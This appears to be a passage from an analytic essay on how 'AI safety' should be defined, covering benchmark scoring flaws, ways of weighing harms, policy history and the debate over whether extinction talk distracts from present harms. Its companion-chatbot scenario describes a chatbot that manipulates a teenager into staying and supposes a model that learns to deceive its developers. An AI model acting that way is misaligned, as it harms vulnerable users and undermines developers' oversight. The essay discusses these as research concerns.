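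Ren and colleagues proposed that machine-learning researchers define AI safety as goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This is a sensible rule for deciding where extra research is needed, because competition between companies will improve the scores that rise with general capabilities anyway. But it is a poor definition for everyone else. If a hospital's chatbot gives 50 wrong doses in every 10,000 answers and a better-informed model gives ten, patients are safer, even if nobody did safety research. The company behind the model would mislead people only if it presented the improvement as proof that it had taken special care or that the model was safer in every other way.

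### What later tests found

Newer studies confirm that there is no single relationship between capability and safety. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over long tasks, more capable models were generally safer, counting only the tasks the agent carried out. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights in everyday life, greater capability brought little or no improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Social harm was the weakest of six scores for 11 of the 15 models, so a benchmark that covered only physical harm would have made most of them look safer.

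Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks which were unsafe. In fact 52.7% were. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge's main score combines these two figures as follows:

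$$\frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

That score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models, even though the program can't distinguish a safe record from an unsafe one.

Another of the tests, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. The score doesn't reflect whether the model refused, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The small model Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of 18 on this test, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. These models are now old, but using a newer model wouldn't fix either flaw in the scoring. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the test changed the ranking, so a customer who picks an agent by one safety score may be guarding against the wrong danger.

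Benchmarks that don't track capability often rank models differently from one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine such benchmarks from Ren and colleagues' data. The three about getting round safeguards gave similar rankings, but the rankings from many of the others had little in common. A model can be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at treating loan applicants equally, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

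An engineer would also object that few of these scores measure risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks, selected using a broad definition of AI safety. Of these, 79% mainly report how often a model passes or fails, and only 36 distinguish mild harm from severe harm. The review suggests multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request in practice. For example, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a million real requests, about 500 concern self-harm and 1,400 involve hate or toxicity, so despite similar refusal rates, the model would answer about 11 requests about self-harm and 69 involving hate or toxicity.

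Those figures measure likelihood but not severity. One answer that helps someone to kill himself is far worse than most insults, so the 11 answers may matter more than the 69, though a benchmark can't determine how much more.

### Sixty deaths or 10,000 smaller harms

Suppose one AI system causes a disaster in which 60 people die. Another gives bad medical advice in 10,000 conversations and harms one person each time. To compare the totals, somebody has to decide how much each smaller harm counts relative to a death.

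If each person killed in the disaster loses 50 years of healthy life, the total loss is 3,000 years. The 10,000 cases of bad advice do the same harm if each person loses about 110 days of health. If the advice usually causes a week of stomach trouble, the total is only about 190 years and the disaster is much worse. If it usually causes an injury that takes a year to heal, the total is 10,000 years and the bad advice is more than three times worse.

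The result is different under a law with a single-incident threshold, such as California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The disaster passes the threshold, and none of the 10,000 conversations does. Even if all 10,000 people died, which would be 167 times the disaster's death toll, none of the conversations would pass the threshold, because each would be a separate incident with one death.

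Legislators have some good reasons for such a threshold. Courts and consumer regulators already deal with individual injuries, and requiring a special report for each one would create too much paperwork for officials. A system that can kill 60 people at once might also be able to kill 60,000, whereas scattered injuries may give people time to notice a fault and correct it.

But scattered harm can be hard to notice. Suppose the medical chatbot makes 10,000 of its users ill, and another 50,000 users would have had the same illness anyway. A statistician who compares the chatbot's users with similar people who don't use it can detect the increase, but can't tell which 10,000 people it harmed. For any one of the 60,000, there is a one in six chance that the chatbot caused the illness. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so without better evidence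 all of them would lose. A regulator could still act on the total, and the chat logs might identify some of the victims.

The comparison changes again if the disaster is only a possibility. A 1% chance each year of 60 deaths means an average loss of 30 years of life a year. If the bad advice leads to the loss of 3,000 years of life annually, a disaster with the same probability would have to kill 6,000 people to match it. Someone who puts catastrophes first would reply that AI could kill far more than 6,000, and that nobody can correct a mistake after extinction. That is a serious argument, but it depends on an estimate made without any past cases, while ordinary health records could provide evidence about the medical advice.

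Lawyers could also argue about what an "incident" is. If one faulty update caused all the bad advice, an engineer would trace the 10,000 injuries to a single failure. A prosecutor might argue the same in court, and the company would answer that each of the 10,000 conversations was a separate event.

### One chatbot, three investigations

Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night. When she says goodbye, it tells her it will be lonely without her. After six months she has stopped seeing her friends, sleeps five hours a night and is failing at school, but she hasn't hurt herself.

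The broad definition covers all of this. An investigator would read the chat history, talk to the girl and her parents, and compare her with similar teenagers who don't use the chatbot. The company could remove the messages that make her feel guilty about leaving, a consumer regulator could require it to do so for all children, and her school or doctor could help her directly. But because so many people share the responsibility, each can wait for somebody else to act.

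Under the catastrophic definition, the girl's troubles are too small to count, but the company's safety team or a government institute might still test whether the model can manipulate people on a large scale, or whether training it to keep users talking has also taught it to deceive its developers. They could use simulated users and never speak to the girl. The remedy for a bad result would be to hold back the model or restrict access to it, while a good result would change nothing for her.

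Safety engineers would start with the product and the people likely to use it. One hazard is that the chatbot keeps a vulnerable child talking while her health gets worse. The engineers would use complaints, chat logs and near misses to estimate how often this ends in severe psychological injury. If the product has two million teenage users and one in 20,000 is injured this way each year, the company should expect 100 such injuries a year. A regulator would have to decide whether that is tolerable. If it isn't, the company would have to change the design, perhaps by making the chatbot end conversations late at night, and then show that injuries had fallen. The girl's lost friends and poor marks wouldn't count by themselves, though her lack of sleep might, because it affects her health.

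If she injured herself badly, the investigations under the broad and engineering definitions would become much more alike, since a severe injury matters under both. The investigation under the catastrophic definition would stay the same. Her parents might also want the company to admit what it had done, which none of the three definitions covers.

Confusion between the definitions could mislead the girl's parents before anything went wrong. A company whose model had passed every test for weapons and loss of control could sincerely call it safe, and the parents would reasonably take this to mean it was safe for her.

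### The four concerns side by side

The table below uses the broad definition and lists only the main entries. Automated tests are useful evidence for some of these harms, but the people who run them can seldom carry out the remedies.

| Concern | Main harm | Most useful evidence | Who has to act | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Deaths and injuries, especially of civilians | Tests on the actual military task under realistic conditions, and investigations of strikes | Armed forces, legislatures, and states that negotiate treaties | Strict testing before use, and legal limits on autonomous weapons |
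| Manipulation | Loss of free choice, and any damage that follows from it | Experiments with people, audits of what chatbots write, and data on how many users the messages reach | Developers, consumer regulators and election authorities | Disclosure of hidden instructions, and rules against deceptive practices |
| Suitability for children | Dependence, self-harm and sexual exploitation | Test accounts, chat logs, and studies that follow children over time | Developers, regulators, courts, police and parents | Safer design, age checks, compensation, and prosecution of offenders |
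| Jobs and wages | Loss of work, pay or bargaining power | Payroll records, household surveys, and developers' data on how people use AI | Legislatures, finance and labour ministries, employers and unions | Income support, retraining, and public spending on new jobs |

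## Should the term be broad or narrow?

People already use "AI safety" in several senses, so looking the phrase up won't settle what it ought to mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask instead which concept of AI safety would be best. They judge each concept by whether it explains why the projects at the centre of the field belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI causes. They argue that the broad definition, which counts all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, does both better than the catastrophic or the engineering definition.

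### What the field has in common

Some safety researchers ask whether any intelligent agent would have a reason to seek power. Others write software that detects when a system receives unusual data. These projects share no method, but both aim to prevent harm from AI, so the broad definition explains why they belong to one field. The engineering definition would exclude the research on power-seeking, and the catastrophic definition would exclude much of the work on unusual data. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the techniques are much the same whether the harm is minor or catastrophic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. They think an even wider definition would fail because it would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and nothing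 would then unite the field.

This argument works well for harms with a shared technical cause, but less well for job losses, which can happen even when a model works perfectly. An economist who designs unemployment insurance and an engineer who filters training data may both want to reduce harm from AI, but they don't need a single field for that, just as lifeguards and heart surgeons don't need one to prevent deaths.

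### Would a broad field rank its work by merit?

For the second task, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the first, the "Safe Scenario", funders choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The other two communities do the same, except that one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering. Because these restrictions exclude some good projects and knowledgeable people, the restricted communities will probably prevent less harm.

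Suppose a funder can pay for two of four projects. A project on biological weapons would prevent 100 units of harm, one on unfair loans 40, one on leaks of private data 30, and one on another kind of catastrophe 20. A funder who can choose any two would pick the first two and prevent 140 units, while a funder restricted to catastrophes would pick the first and last and prevent 120. The unrestricted funder can never do worse, provided that they know these figures and act on them.

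The weak step is the condition that projects are ranked by merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include it in their description of the Safe Scenario, but don't show that a field with a broad name would behave this way. A definition determines which projects can compete, but not how reviewers choose between them. If reviewers preferred projects with quick, measurable results, they might choose the loans and the data leaks, and the broad field would then prevent only 70 units.

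Researchers in a broad field may not choose the most important problems. Those whom Bo and colleagues surveyed valued studies of people more than they carried them out, largely because they lacked time and money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. They count this in favour of the broad definition, but it would also draw a broad field towards the harms that are easiest to measure. A narrow definition doesn't guarantee a focus on extreme risks either, since few of the papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety research dealt directly with such risks.

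Harding and Kirk-Giannini's better argument is about gatekeeping. Under the catastrophic definition, an experiment on a current model counts as safety research only if its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the team that already worried about catastrophes would think to present it as relevant to future systems. Under the broad definition, both papers would be judged by their findings.

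They also warn that a company could use the catastrophic definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation of its current products. But Fearnley and Habli note that when "safety" covers every desirable property, a company can more easily pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in a broad field, work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. If it doesn't, as they suspect, then putting it first was making people less safe.

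The logic is sound, but it requires a committee to compare a well-documented harm with an event that has never happened. A cautious committee may prefer the documented harm just because the application has better numbers. The broad definition would let a funder guard against this by reserving part of its budget for work on catastrophes. But the funder would then give up ranking every project by merit alone, the feature that made the Safe Scenario look safest.

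### The case for a narrow term

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants separate names for preventing extinction and making loans fair because, as he told Albergotti, "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". The problems do differ in important ways, since a bank that finds its loans were unfair can change the software and compensate people, whereas nobody could correct a mistake after extinction. But people can still treat the two differently under a shared name, just as doctors treat cancer and malaria differently although both are diseases.

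Albergotti objects to giving one institution too many jobs. He asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check that companies' products were safe and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all this well. This is a good argument against a single regulator for AI, but a government can use a broad term and still divide the work, as it does with "health". The danger is that officials name an institute after the term and then give it everything the term covers. Albergotti noted that the mandate of the American AI Safety Institute already ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

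Fearnley and Habli also cite John Tasioulas as someone worried about overloading the term. He said that the Bletchley declaration had stretched safety to include nearly all values, but his full comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), gives little support to a narrow definition. He hoped the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive". In the same collection, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both could be right, because Tasioulas was describing the declaration and Mittelstadt was describing the agenda.

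Nobody at Bletchley said which of the declaration's many values should come first. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration international agreement on AI safety is a good start* describes "safety" as a politically neutral banner under which rival factions could meet, but calls the declaration's values a "highly unstructured list". The declaration names privacy separately from human rights, for example, and fairness separately from ethics. The lack of priorities is also a difficulty for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because people who agree only that AI should do less harm have no common scale for comparing a loss of privacy with a broken leg, so they can't rank projects by merit.

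A broad definition could also provoke a political backlash. In March 2024, Albergotti reported on this worry from someone who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee. The attendee feared that conservatives might come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI", because a broad definition grouped content moderation, which divides the parties, with the nonpartisan issue of biological weapons. Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that people preoccupied with diversity were benefiting from a "purposeful confusion of terms".

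Later events partly support this. In 2025 the British government removed bias from its institute's remit and "safety" from the institute's name. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called this a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus. The American commerce secretary complained about censorship when he renamed his own institute. But a narrower term might also have met opposition. Accelerationists also oppose rules meant to prevent catastrophes, and Vice President Vance's remark about "hand-wringing about safety" fits people who fear extinction at least as well as people who study bias.

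A broad definition can also win political support. Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the American approach covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, all of which had some support in both parties. She was right at least about children, since Republicans and Democrats have sponsored chatbot bills together. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. They say that concern rises when the subject is work, relationships or mental health, based on earlier research and a test of messages on 1,063 people. But concern in a survey is not yet political action, and the fear of losing control can move at least some politicians, since Sanders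 and Casar introduced a bill against superintelligence ten months after the paper.

Some of the people who care most about present harms don't want the broad term either. Chen draws on research about American prisons, where calls for "safety" turned proposals for structural change into administrative projects. If a city's housing software treats poor applicants badly, an official responsible for AI safety might order a better test of the software and never ask why the city has so few homes.

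### Safety for whom?

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson start from how people use the technology. In a 2023 article that Albergotti quotes, they warned that unchecked digital technologies serve "power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy", and concluded that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, Lazar wants sociotechnical research on AI safety to combine deep technical work with equally thorough study of incentives and power.

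Suppose a government uses face recognition to identify everyone at a protest. If engineers make the software more reliable, fewer bystanders will get into trouble by mistake, but the government will identify more of the protesters. Someone who examined only the software would call this an improvement in safety.

The example shows that technical work is not enough. But "freedom" would describe the protesters' loss just as well as "safety", and would make it clearer that the remedy is political. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that it is still unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice and how it differs from other AI safety work.

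The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for a broad definition rests partly on how people use the word "safety" in other fields. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) say that safety rules for medicines, air travel and food protect public trust and "core values", such as whether food will stay affordable. Food prices matter a great deal, but food safety inspectors don't regulate them, so the comparison is weak.

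They are more convincing about who decides which harms matter. Women are the main victims of pornographic deepfakes, and low-paid workers in poorer countries do much of the unpleasant work of preparing training data. A panel without members of either group could easily rank both harms low. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) similarly argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

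Davies and Birtwistle also predicted that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude all existing AI systems, but California's law on catastrophic risk applies to models that companies already sell, and developers test whether current models can help with weapons. Such a definition does exclude most of the harm these models do, which was the institute's larger worry.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

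Much of the disagreement depends on whether talking about future AI catastrophes distracts people from present harms. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this advice and disputes it. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford lecturer Lulu Shi said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing dangers such as surveillance, according to the University of Oxford.

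Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in two premises. According to the first, talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians write laws for future systems.

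The second premise is that these effects distract people from dealing with the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues then look for evidence of cause and effect. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people more worried about extinction. More money could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They note that academics and members of civil society signed the best-known statement on extinction alongside the executives. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but they are right to ask for evidence that extinction talk causes these effects. It may still do so even if that evidence is lacking.

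In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

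Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about extinction than in the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
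| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | -0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of them would look true by chance.

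Only the -0.42 looks like evidence of distraction. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result may well have been chance, although that experiment had no British participants. Every group in it rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else.

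This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect public opinion, but much weaker evidence about budgets and laws. A participant can rate two risks nine out of ten each, but a funder with £10 million has to divide it between them, and a minister who spends an afternoon on biological weapons has less time for hiring software. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also different from following years of news coverage.

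When the University of Zurich announced the finding, Hoes said only that debate about long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less cautious. It cites the experiments and concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a fairer reading, that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

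The institutional claim would be hard to test. A researcher could compare what foundations and parliaments did before and after extinction became front-page news in 2023, but ChatGPT had been released only a few months earlier, and its effects would be hard to separate from those of the news coverage. It might work better to compare countries where newspapers covered extinction a lot with countries where they hardly mentioned it.

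The evidence so far is mixed. Research on ethics kept its share of conference papers while research on safety grew. California passed a law on catastrophic risk and one on companion chatbots within a few weeks of each other in 2025, so at least one legislature could deal with both. The best example on the other side is the Bletchley summit, whose organisers left bias and mass automation to other bodies, though nobody knows whether including them would have led to more action on either.

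People also disagree about what would count as a distraction. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the hostility between the camps to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. Someone who thinks this is practically impossible will see work on it as a waste of time, while someone who thinks it likely will see almost all other work that way. An experiment on attention can't show which of them is right.

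### Three ways to be clearer

The simplest proposal is to name the specific harm instead of using the term "AI safety". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that "[i]f you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes". Doing this would improve most laws, opinion polls and company announcements. A voter learns more from hearing that a candidate wants "stricter rules on chatbots for children" than from hearing that she is "for AI safety".

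People can't always list what they need to name, so they still need broad terms for things like an institute or a budget for harms that nobody has identified yet. Specific names can also hide a common cause, as when one team deals with hate speech and another with bomb-making although both problems come from the same training data. New words don't stay precise for long either. Researchers on extinction risk moved from "safety" to "alignment", and *Alignment and safety part one* recalls one who said he did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". It adds that he might have said the opposite five years earlier. "Alignment" can also be a euphemism. Bristow and colleagues object that calling a system "misaligned" when it wrongly damages someone's credit score makes the harm sound milder than it is.

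Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would keep AI safety and AI ethics as separate fields that work together on shared problems, which they call "critical bridging". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a merger instead, with both kinds of research appearing at the same conferences. Separate fields can keep their own methods and check each other's assumptions. One shared problem is that safeguards interfere with each other. For example, a method that makes a model less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups. Another is whether many AI systems that are safe individually are safe together. Of the 163 papers that engaged seriously with the other field or tried to combine the two, only six considered this second problem.

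Bridging the two fields takes time, and the papers that do so tend to discuss values and governance, where it is easiest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 such papers, none of which dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that kept to one field. They also accept that some aims may be incompatible, and that searching for common ground could then weaken regulation. For instance, publishing a model's weights lets poor countries use it cheaply, but it also lets criminals remove its safeguards. Joint research can measure both effects but can't remove the conflict. Bridging two fields also leaves out people who belong to neither, such as labour economists and arms-control lawyers, whose expertise matters most for jobs and weapons.

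The third option is for every document about AI safety to state its scope. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers, practitioners and policymakers to be "explicit about their own conceptualisations of safety". They think a broader term might even encourage this, because developers who write a safety case would have to specify which harms they had considered and to whom the remaining risk was acceptable. A company could write, for example, "We tested this model for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but not for its effects on children, hiring decisions or jobs."

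A statement of scope takes little effort to write and doesn't require the two camps to agree. But readers learn only what the writer means by safety, not whether that definition is sensible, and a company could disclose a very narrow scope and consider its duty done. Many people will also never see the statement. Anyone who saw only the Bletchley programme, for example, would have missed the British government's broad definition. A parent deciding whether to let her son use a chatbot would need to see a sentence about children where she downloads the app, not on page 40 of a safety framework.

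The three proposals can be combined. A broad name is good enough for a conference or a coalition, where people can ask each other what they mean. A law, a test or a promise to customers needs to name the harm it covers, because someone has to be able to tell whether the company has complied.
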